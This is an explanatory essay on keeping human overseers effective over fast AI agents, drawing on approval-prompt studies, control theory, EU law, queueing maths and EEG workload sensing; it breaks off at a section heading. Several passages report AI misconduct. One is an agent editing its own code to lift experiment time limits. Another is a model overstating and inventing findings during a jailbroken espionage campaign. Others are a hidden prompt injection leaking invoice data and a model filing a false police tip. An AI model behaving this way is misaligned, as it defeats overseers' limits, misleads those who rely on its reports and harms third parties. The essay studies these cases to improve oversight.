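# Can cognitive augmentation keep human overseers meaningfully in the loop of fast AI?

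## What does it mean for a person to be meaningfully in the loop?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to change what the system does. Lawmakers, armed forces and technology companies rely on it because a person may catch errors that the system would otherwise act on, and can answer for the result. Oversight becomes harder when the system acts faster, or in greater volume, than its supervisor can follow. One proposed remedy is cognitive augmentation, which is technology that aims to increase what a person can perceive, remember or decide while working. Examples range from sensors that estimate how overloaded a supervisor is to software that takes over part of the work when the load is too high. Whether cognitive augmentation can keep a supervisor in charge depends on what being in charge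 means, and the phrase "in the loop" is less specific about that than it seems.

### In, on and out of the loop

One engineer might supervise an AI agent that maintains a company's live servers. The agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and then issues commands to other software. It reads error reports, edits settings, restarts services and deletes data nobody needs any more.

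The engineer is *in the loop* if the agent cannot act until she approves. If it proposes to delete an old database, the database stays until she clicks to approve. She is *on the loop* if the agent acts unless she intervenes. She then watches a running list of its actions, and the deletion goes ahead unless she presses a stop button. She is *out of the loop* if the agent acts and nobody can approve or interrupt the action. She may learn of the deletion the next morning.

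Campaigners against autonomous weapons use the same terms. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, applied "on the loop" to robots that select targets and fire under an operator who can override them, and "out of the loop" to robots that do so with no human input. A 2013 briefing by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, matched these to the US government's terms, "human-supervised" and "autonomous" weapon systems. The 2012 report also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop. The label therefore describes who may act and when, but not whether the supervision makes any difference.

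Programmers now encounter these arrangements at work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes how its programming agent, Claude Code, long asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file, which put them in the loop. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* prefers to open three or four sessions at once, let an automated check approve the commands, and look in when he needs to. He is on the loop, and nearly out of it for any single command.

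### Why a click may control nothing

In August 2026 Anthropic made that automated check the default for its individual and team customers and published figures on how human approval had been working. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most prompts concern harmless commands. It is more informative that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

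The company also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even fresh testers let most of the dangerous commands through. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than an engineer with live servers. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which is the engineer's situation in the example.

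Reviewers did better, but still not well, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on ways of granting permissions. Participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions shown to them in prompts, about 40%. The two studies used different requests, so the difference between 40% and 86% doesn't show which group was more careful.

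People approve agents' actions without reviewing them partly out of habit. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. But often the prompt doesn't show what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper traces 31 of 290 reports about agents and files to uninformative prompts of this kind. Another 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

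*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. When the agent asks permission to send the report, the tool, recipient and file name all look right. Only the file's history reveals the breach, and an ordinary permission prompt doesn't show that history, so even a careful reviewer can't detect the breach from the prompt.

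In one study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, each volunteer using one of four approval screens. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. The share fell to 43.3% when the screen added the exact command, and to 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a full log. It was 24.2% when the screen combined those facts into one statement of what the action would do. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. The benefit of combining them is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

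The number of approvals is still not a good measure of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users of agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, so a user who has stopped reading approval prompts may still be watching for trouble.

### Tracking and tracing

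Philosophers call the missing element *meaningful human control*, which means that a person's reasons and understanding affect what the system does, and that someone can answer for it. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36, and adds that no definition has been universally accepted since.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins its detailed account with the reasons why being in the loop is not enough. A person may influence one part of a process while the morally important part lies elsewhere. Their task may be to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They may also be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

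For their positive account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action when the decision-making mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They extend the "mechanism" to include the machines through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

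*Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would change if they did. Suppose the engineer wants obsolete data deleted and customers' records kept, and the agent deletes every database that nobody has opened for ninety days. For months the results match her wishes. Then it deletes a tax archive that nobody opens between audits, because its deletions had always depended on the date of last use rather than on her reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier with the same fault, which told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

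*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. If the agent's developers know its weaknesses but consider its use the customer's responsibility, while the engineer accepts responsibility but overestimates the agent, nobody satisfies the condition, even if everyone acted in good faith.

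Neither condition requires someone to approve each action. In the weapons debate, this is disputed. Peter Asaro and others insist that an operator must decide on each attack close to the moment it happens, while Roorda argues that proper planning before deployment can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders currently understand the weapons well enough for planning to be sufficient. By the same reasoning, the server agent could be under meaningful human control while the engineer sleeps, provided it tracked the right reasons and someone who understood it was accountable for it. The engineer's approvals add control only when they bring in reasons the agent would otherwise miss. On this account, people also lack control over actions that result from manipulation or strong nudging, which is relevant to any system that steers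 its overseer's attention.

### A test with five parts

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and everyone around it. We need narrower criteria to judge whether augmentation helps one supervisor at one screen. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) treats lowering risk as the aim of oversight. An effective overseer has an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), knows of the risk and the action (epistemic access), can decide on the action and carry it through (self-control), and wants to do so (fitting intentions).

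For practical use it helps to divide these differently. Epistemic access covers both the facts that reach the screen and the overseer's grasp of them, and either can fail alone. Time deserves a place of its own, because Sterz and colleagues note that a shortage of it damages knowledge and causal power alike: an override that exists for a split second is no override. Good intentions drop out, since no sensor or aid supplies them, though an overseer who does not care will fail however good the equipment. That leaves five questions to put to any arrangement:

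- Time: can the person reach a judgement before the action takes effect, or at least before its effects become irreversible?
- Information: does the person see what the action will do and what led up to it, as well as the command itself?
- Understanding: does the person know what the system can and cannot do, and grasp what this action would lead to?
- Attention: is the person's mind on the task at the moment that matters? Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off.
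- Authority: will a refusal or correction take effect, and is the person free to make it? A broken stop button fails here. So may a rule that every override needs a written report, if it deters people from overriding.

Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. They also compete with each other. Better information took up time in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with the screen that led to the fewest unsafe approvals. At the slower pace, a reviewer who does nothing else can handle a little over a hundred requests an hour. An agent that asks more often than that would push the reviewer back towards clicking through requests without properly reviewing them.

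Having too little authority also affects how overseers see their own role in an outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a drone-oversight study, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a similar legal test. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification and the safety components of critical infrastructure. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely,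 with a stop button or something similar, and to remain aware of automation bias, the habit of following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

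Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers information, understanding and authority, but it does not specify how long an overseer must have to decide. It addresses attention by requiring that overseers be enabled to monitor the system and to remain aware of automation bias, though a person can know about that bias and still succumb to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as unsolved the problem of setting clear standards for "effective" oversight and for when an overseer counts as recognising automation bias.

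The obligations are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The article's wording is unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the consolidated text of July 2026, marks no amendment to it.

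The server agent may not come under Article 14. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that manages trouble tickets or optimises a network, because it has no direct safety function. An agent that can take down a company's whole business could well fall outside the high-risk category for the same reason.

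### What augmentation tries to change

Work on augmentation draws on the idea of *mental workload* from the study of human performance. It means the demand of a task relative to the person's capacity at that moment, so the same queue of approvals may be manageable at ten in the morning and overwhelming at three at night. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had twenty minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or under fifteen seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Researchers commonly measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after the task, which is too late to help them during it. When Hossain and colleagues used it, the average score rose from 27.3 with the ordinary prompt to 43.0 with the consequence screen.

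*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The engineer may see that the agent has changed a firewall rule, understand that the change cuts off the backup server, and anticipate that tonight's backup will fail. If she misses any of these steps, her approval is worthless, which can happen when she has too little to do as well as when she has too much.

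Augmentation takes four main forms. *State sensing* uses signals such as heart rate, gaze, typing or brain activity to compute a *cognitive state gauge*, a running estimate of workload or attention. A device that uses spontaneous brain activity, without any command from the user, is called a *passive brain-computer interface*. *Adaptive automation* automatically changes how much the machine does according to the task or the operator's state. In *adaptable* automation, the operator makes that change, for instance by slowing the rate at which the agent produces requests. *Decision aids* work on the material being reviewed rather than the person's state, as the consequence screen did, or as a filter does when it selects which outputs deserve review. The fourth form works more directly with the brain. An interface may detect a response from neural signals before the hand moves, and stimulation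 applies weak currents or magnetic pulses to try to improve performance.

State sensing and adaptive automation usually work together in a cycle. Sensors record the engineer's pupils and heartbeat, and software infers from them whether she is overloaded. If she is, the system applies a *mitigation*, such as holding back routine messages or taking over a task, and keeps measuring to see whether her load falls. Each step can fail separately. The sensor may pick up noise, a fast pulse may come from coffee rather than overload, and the mitigation may not help even when the inference is correct. Classifying workload accurately therefore doesn't show that the system helps the engineer catch more errors.

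The mitigation can also change the engineer's role in oversight. If the system relieves her by approving routine deletions itself, she moves from being in the loop to being on the loop for those deletions. She may not notice this change, which is based on an inference about her state that she did not make. She gains time and attention for the remaining requests, but her authority over the routine deletions now depends on whether she can still see and reverse them, which the system's designers and her employer decide.

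## How much faster than a person is the machine, and when can a person still act?

The engineer can reverse a deletion only if she learns of it soon enough, and an agent can outpace her in three ways. The problem is *latency* if harm occurs before she can react. It is *throughput* if the agent takes more actions than she can review, even if any one of them could wait. It is *comprehension* if each action takes too long to understand, even if there are only a few a day and none is urgent. These problems need different remedies. For example, a second reviewer doubles the number of requests the team can handle but doesn't make a script easier to understand.

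### When harm arrives first

A person waiting to press a single button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second to react. Choosing between buttons takes longer, and so does reacting to a surprise. A driver who meets an unexpected obstacle typically takes about a second and a half to brake. Drivers who have let the car steer itself usually need a few seconds to take back the wheel, and longer to work out what is happening around them. These are all practised movements in response to something familiar, but overseers of AI agents usually have to read. People act on information slowly, at about ten bits a second by one widely cited estimate. Even an ordinary permission prompt took about 16 seconds in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

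Some decisions in missile defence allow far less time than that. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon of a ship's radar until it is some 25 to 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, it covers 27 kilometres in 90 seconds. At three times the speed of sound, it takes less than 30 seconds. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, decide that it is hostile and fire. If they rely on a gun that can only hit targets within two kilometres, they have about seven seconds to hit the slower missile and two to hit the faster one. Navies therefore give such guns an automatic mode, in which they find, track and fire at targets without an order. The crew still decides whether to switch that mode on, and can do so hours earlier.

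A timed veto is a compromise between requiring a person's approval and full automation. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, reproduces a ten-level scale of automation. At level six, the operator has a limited time to veto an action before the machine carries it out. Whether that amounts to control depends on the length of the window, since two seconds is enough time to press a button but not to find out whether the target is an airliner. People can also meet a deadline by considering less information. In one study in the review, pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately because they relied only on the most conspicuous cues.

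Quicker human reactions therefore matter only within a narrow range of deadlines. An aid that saves a fifth of a second could decide the outcome when the deadline is one second. It makes almost no difference when the deadline is ninety seconds, and none when it is a thousandth of a second.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Electronic trading systems work at that last speed, yet one of their most expensive accidents left people plenty of time to press a button. It happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement with the firm.

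A technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, but missed the eighth. There, incoming orders set off an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

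Nobody can review 1,500 trades a second, but stopping them took only one decision. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to make that decision. Even before that, between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent a group of employees 97 emails that identified the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen raised no alarm, did not display the account's limit, and lagged as volume rose. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the large position came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new software from the seven servers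 where it worked. That set off the old function on those servers too.

Someone with quicker reflexes would only have made that mistake sooner, because Knight's staff didn't understand what the machine was doing. An automatic limit would have worked without that understanding. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have halted the orders almost at once.

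### More actions than anyone can review

AI agents are much slower than trading software, and their pace varies a great deal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and made several requests a second at its peak. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system and reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Fortune (2026) reported about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. That averages only 150 to 180 actions an hour.

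Suppose a person had had to approve each of those actions. A careful reviewer can handle about a hundred requests an hour, so two reviewers on duty at all times could have kept up with the average rate, provided they didn't start approving out of habit. A peak of just two actions a second would have required more than sixty reviewers.

Research on supervising vehicles has found similar limits. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants commanded missiles in flight while being interrupted by messages. Participants could handle up to 16 missiles before their performance fell, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic control. Other researchers put the limit for drones lower, and it falls further when each vehicle needs more manual control.

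Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a more general answer. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive per hour and *s* the average time, in hours, that a reviewer spends on each. Their product is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the requests would fill:

ρ = λs

The simplest model has one reviewer, who takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, and review times vary in such a way that the request under review always has, on average, a full *s* still to go. If a new request finds *L* others ahead of it on average, including the one under review, its average wait is W = Ls. But *L* also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request spends waiting and under review, so L = λ(W + s). Substituting this into the first equation gives W = ρ(W + s), and therefore:

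W = ρs / (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

Suppose the engineer now supervises several agents, which together send her 54 requests an hour, and she spends 60 seconds on each. Her load is 0.9, and the average request waits 0.9 × 60 / 0.1 = 540 seconds, or 9 minutes. If an aid cuts her review time to 40 seconds, her load falls to 0.6 and the average wait falls to 0.6 × 40 / 0.4 = 60 seconds, so cutting review time by a third cuts the wait by eight-ninths.

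At 1,200 requests an hour, the same aid helps very little. It raises the number she reviews from 60 an hour (5%) to 90 (7.5%), which lowers her load from 20 to about 13, but the queue still never stops growing. To review every request, she would have to decide each one in three seconds.

| Requests an hour | At 60 seconds each | At 40 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1-minute wait | 20-second wait |
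| 54 | 9-minute wait | 1-minute wait |
| 80 | Growing queue, 75% reviewed | 5-minute 20-second wait |
| 1,200 | Growing queue, 5% reviewed | Growing queue, 7.5% reviewed |

Augmentation therefore helps when the workload is near the limit of what a person can handle, but not when it is far beyond that limit. It may help most just past the point where an unaided person falls behind. At 80 requests an hour, for example, the aid turns an ever-growing backlog into a wait of about five minutes. An engineer with 30 requests an hour hardly needs it.

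The model ignores the fact that agents often send requests in bursts, which lengthens the waits, and that nobody can review a request a minute for eight hours without tiring. It also ignores the fact that an agent that needs approval stops until it gets an answer, so it can't add to the queue indefinitely. If an overloaded engineer is in the loop, agents therefore stand idle, which gives her employer a reason to stop requiring her approval. If she is on the loop, the agents carry on, and with a 9-minute queue she sees each action about nine minutes after it happened.

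The usefulness of reviewing 5% of an agent's actions depends on how often a fault recurs. If the agent makes the same mistake twenty times in an hour, a random 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one instance, and a 7.5% sample has a 79% chance. If it deletes the wrong database once, the chances of sampling that action are 5% and 7.5%. A filter for risky actions could do much better than a random sample, as long as it detects them.

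### Actions that take too long to understand

A reviewer can also fall behind when there are very few requests. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) discusses a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating AI agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer. Reading those messages at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes about half an hour, so two such tasks an hour would fill a reviewer's time before they checked any of the claims in the messages.

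Checking only an agent's answer is quicker than examining how it got there, but it can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents on routine laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they examined its procedure, they found that it had used a single fly to stand for the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong result.

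An overseer can save time by reviewing larger pieces of work less often, as the attackers of 2025 did with their AI. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If each piece of work took an hour and each review ten minutes, one operator could keep six going at once.

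But the operators were reading the AI's own account of its work, and a reviewer who sees only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. Reviewing each step separately would not have been safe either, because the attackers got Claude to carry out the operation by dividing it into tasks that looked legitimate one at a time. A reviewer who sees only single steps may not see what they add up to.

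### Acting beforehand

Passi and Singh distinguish three times when a person can act: *steering* before the agent starts, *real-time monitoring* while it works and *post-hoc auditing* after it finishes. The idea is older than AI agents. Chen and colleagues cite a sequence by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. They add that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instructions were. This preparation therefore matters more when there is less time to intervene.

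Acting beforehand avoids the latency problem, because the person can take their time over a decision that the machine later applies at its own speed. The engineer might give the agent no access to customer databases, cap its deletions at ten an hour, and require approval for anything she can't restore from a backup. US brokers must already set similar limits under the SEC's market access rule, which requires them to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

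The machine must not be able to change the limits placed on it. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code, instead of making the experiments faster. If the engineer's agent can change its own settings file, a cap on deletions should not be in that file.

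Someone also has to think of the limit in advance. The biology team argued over how much method to put into its instructions. A sparse prompt left the agent to fill gaps with its own assumptions, while a detailed one required the scientists to work out much of the analysis they wanted to delegate. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. Writing instructions therefore moves some of the comprehension problem to before the run, when the person has time to think but doesn't yet know what will go wrong.

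### Acting while the machine runs

All three limits apply at once when a person monitors an agent. The overseer must find the important action among many others, understand it, and respond before it does harm. Passi and Singh observe that developers tend to provide pause buttons and confirmation prompts, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Without that account, the overseer may not be able to tell when to pause the agent, and the button is then of little use.

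A well-chosen cue can make an agent's errors easier to spot. The biology team's lead researcher checked an analysis of how flies walk by looking at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs move alternately in a walking fly, so if the two lines rose and fell together, something had already gone wrong. Checking the plot takes a glance, while reading the log might take half an hour. But this check misses some errors. For example, some programming languages number the first video frame zero and others number it one. An agent that confuses them shifts every label by a frame, and the plot still looks right. The team mostly examined its agents' work after each run rather than watching them continuously, so the example is better evidence that such cues help people understand an analysis than that they help people stop an agent in time.

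Software can stop a process when a person would be too slow. Stock exchanges have used *circuit breakers*, automatic halts in trading, since the crash of October 1987. Under current US rules, for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts trading in all shares for fifteen minutes, and a 13% fall halts it again. A 20% fall ends trading until the next day. People chose these percentages in advance, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop trading, and the halt gives traders time to find out what is happening.

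Even a short halt can help. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic mechanism paused trading in a major share-index futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Five seconds is hardly enough time for anyone to work out what has gone wrong, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the rush of selling.

A breaker works only if it measures the right thing. Knight's faulty orders bought some shares and sold others, and the index moved little that day, so the orders did not come close to triggering a market-wide halt. A breaker that compared the orders leaving Knight's system with those entering it would have detected the fault within seconds. For the engineer's agent, a sudden rise in deletions is probably a better trigger than a slow website, which customers may not notice until the data is gone.

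AI developers have begun to build similar devices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) for use in testing its models. If a model aggressively tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person can then take an hour to investigate without making matters worse. This depends on the classifier recognising the attempt, because it alerts nobody to actions it lets through.

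Stopping can be harmful. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a ship under attack can't suspend its defences for fifteen minutes. Slowing the machine is sometimes a better choice, as in an experiment with drone operators that slowed the vehicles. In the queue example, if the agents send 36 requests an hour instead of 54, the engineer's load falls to 0.6 even at her old pace of 60 seconds, and the average wait drops from 9 minutes to 90 seconds. At 1,200 requests an hour, no plausible aid would speed her up twentyfold, but her employer could slow the agents by that much. Doing so gives up much of the speed that made the agents worth using, and only whoever controls them can do it. Hugging Face, for example, could not slow down the agents that were attacking it.

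### Acting afterwards

An audit has no deadline of its own, but people can repair the harm it finds only if that harm is still reversible. The biologists could rerun the fruit fly analysis with little effort, but Knight couldn't simply cancel its trades once it understood them.

Delay can make an audit useless even when the action was slow and simple. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a case. In the text published in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched the description.

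Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The tip did no known harm because, by luck rather than oversight, it was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. If detectives had received it in July, they could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed.

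Faster reactions would not have helped here, because nobody was looking at the form, which was short and easy to understand. The limits set beforehand also had a gap. In its October report, quoted by ABC News, Anthropic explained that its instructions had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but had not forbidden it to send in forms. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the review that uncovered this and other cases. The review came too late to stop the police tip, but it led to a stricter limit on later tests that doesn't depend on anyone watching them.

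## Can sensors tell when an overseer is overloaded?

An employer could slow the agents or hold back routine requests when the engineer is overloaded, but only if it could tell when she was. She could report it herself, but an overloaded person has little attention to spare for a questionnaire. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of workload that they can record while a person works.

### What the signals measure

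*Electroencephalography* (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small voltages that large groups of brain cells produce when active together. Software splits the recording into frequency bands and measures the power, or strength, of each. Theta waves, at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, tend to strengthen over the front of the head when someone has to hold more in memory. Alpha waves, at about 8 to 12 cycles a second, tend to weaken over the parietal area, towards the back, when a task engages the brain more.

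*Near-infrared imaging* shines light through the skull and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the reading shows which areas are receiving fresh blood. Other sensors detect effects elsewhere in the body, such as wider pupils or a faster pulse. Software can also infer workload from behaviour, such as how quickly someone responds or how often they click.

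| Signal | Usual change under higher workload | Speed | What corrupts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Stronger frontal theta, weaker parietal alpha | Milliseconds to record, but seconds of signal for a usable estimate | Blinks, muscle activity, movement, electrical equipment |
| Near-infrared imaging | More oxygenated blood at the front of the brain | Several seconds | Head movement, dense hair, blood flow in the scalp |
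| Pupil size | Wider pupils | One to two seconds | Changes in light, direction of gaze, blinks |
| Heart rhythm | Faster and more regular beats | Seconds for rate, often minutes for variability | Exercise, emotion, temperature, breathing |
| Behaviour | Slower responses, more errors or more inputs | Only as often as the person acts | Differences in strategy, long periods with nothing to do |

Alsanousi and Prabhu (2026), in *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, reviewed 37 sources and found no signal that is both specific to mental load and easy to use at work. EEG is fairly specific but awkward to record while someone is moving. A wristband can measure pulse and sweating all day, but both also respond to stress and heat.

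Frontal theta has the best support among the EEG measures. A meta-analysis in the review found that load shifts theta power by about 0.68 standard deviations, and another found a shift of 0.72 for pupil size in educational tasks. These are solid differences between averages, but a gauge has to classify one person at one moment. If readings under low and high load form two bell curves 0.7 standard deviations apart, the best threshold classifies only about 64% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Designers try to improve on this by combining signals and calibrating gauges to each person.

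Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, used eight kinds of sensor on 14 airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots corrected drifts in altitude while setting headings from spoken commands. In the hardest condition, they had to set the heading from three commands earlier. Frontal theta, near-infrared readings and heart rate changed with difficulty, but gaze patterns and parietal alpha did not. Theta at the best electrode differed between the easiest of the four levels and the two hardest, but not between any two adjacent levels. Heart rate rose by about eight beats a minute from the easiest level to the hardest, but a short walk could cause the same rise.

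### From electrode to trigger

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, connected an EEG gauge to a realistic air traffic control simulator so that the controller's brain activity changed the radar display. Nine electrodes on the front and back of the head each took 256 readings a second. Software cut the signal into two-second epochs, starting a new one every eighth of a second. It used a forehead electrode to remove the effect of blinks and discarded epochs with jumps too abrupt to come from the brain.

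For each remaining epoch, the software measured frontal theta and parietal alpha power and combined them into a score:

y(t) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(t) + b

Here fᵢ(t) is the power at one electrode and frequency at time *t*, wᵢ is the weight given to that measurement, and *b* is a constant. The weights came from a calibration in which each controller handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. A statistical procedure kept the measurements that best distinguished easy from hard traffic and gave the rest a weight of zero. The software averaged the scores over the last 30 seconds and compared the average with a threshold set for that controller.

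In a simplified example with invented numbers, the score is 0.3 times one theta measurement, minus 0.2 times one alpha measurement, plus a constant of 0.4. In quiet traffic, theta is 1.0 and alpha is 2.0, so the score is 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.30. When traffic builds, theta rises to 1.8 and alpha falls to 1.2, so the score is 0.54 − 0.24 + 0.4 = 0.70. If the threshold is 0.48, roughly the average in the study, the first score counts as low workload and the second as high.

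The 30-second average delays the response. If the score jumps from 0.30 to 0.70, the average takes 13.5 seconds to pass 0.48. Aricò and colleagues chose 30 seconds with the help of controllers and other experts, as a compromise between a responsive index and a display that doesn't keep switching back and forth. An engineer who spends 16 seconds on a permission prompt would have nearly finished by the time help arrived.

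The classifier was right 75% of the time on average when tested on held-back parts of the calibration data. That figure may be too high. Neighbouring epochs shared fifteen-sixteenths of their signal, so if some fell into the training data and others into the test data, the classifier was partly tested on signal it had been trained on. But the live index may have been more accurate than single epochs, because averaging over 30 seconds removes many brief errors.

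### What the controllers gained

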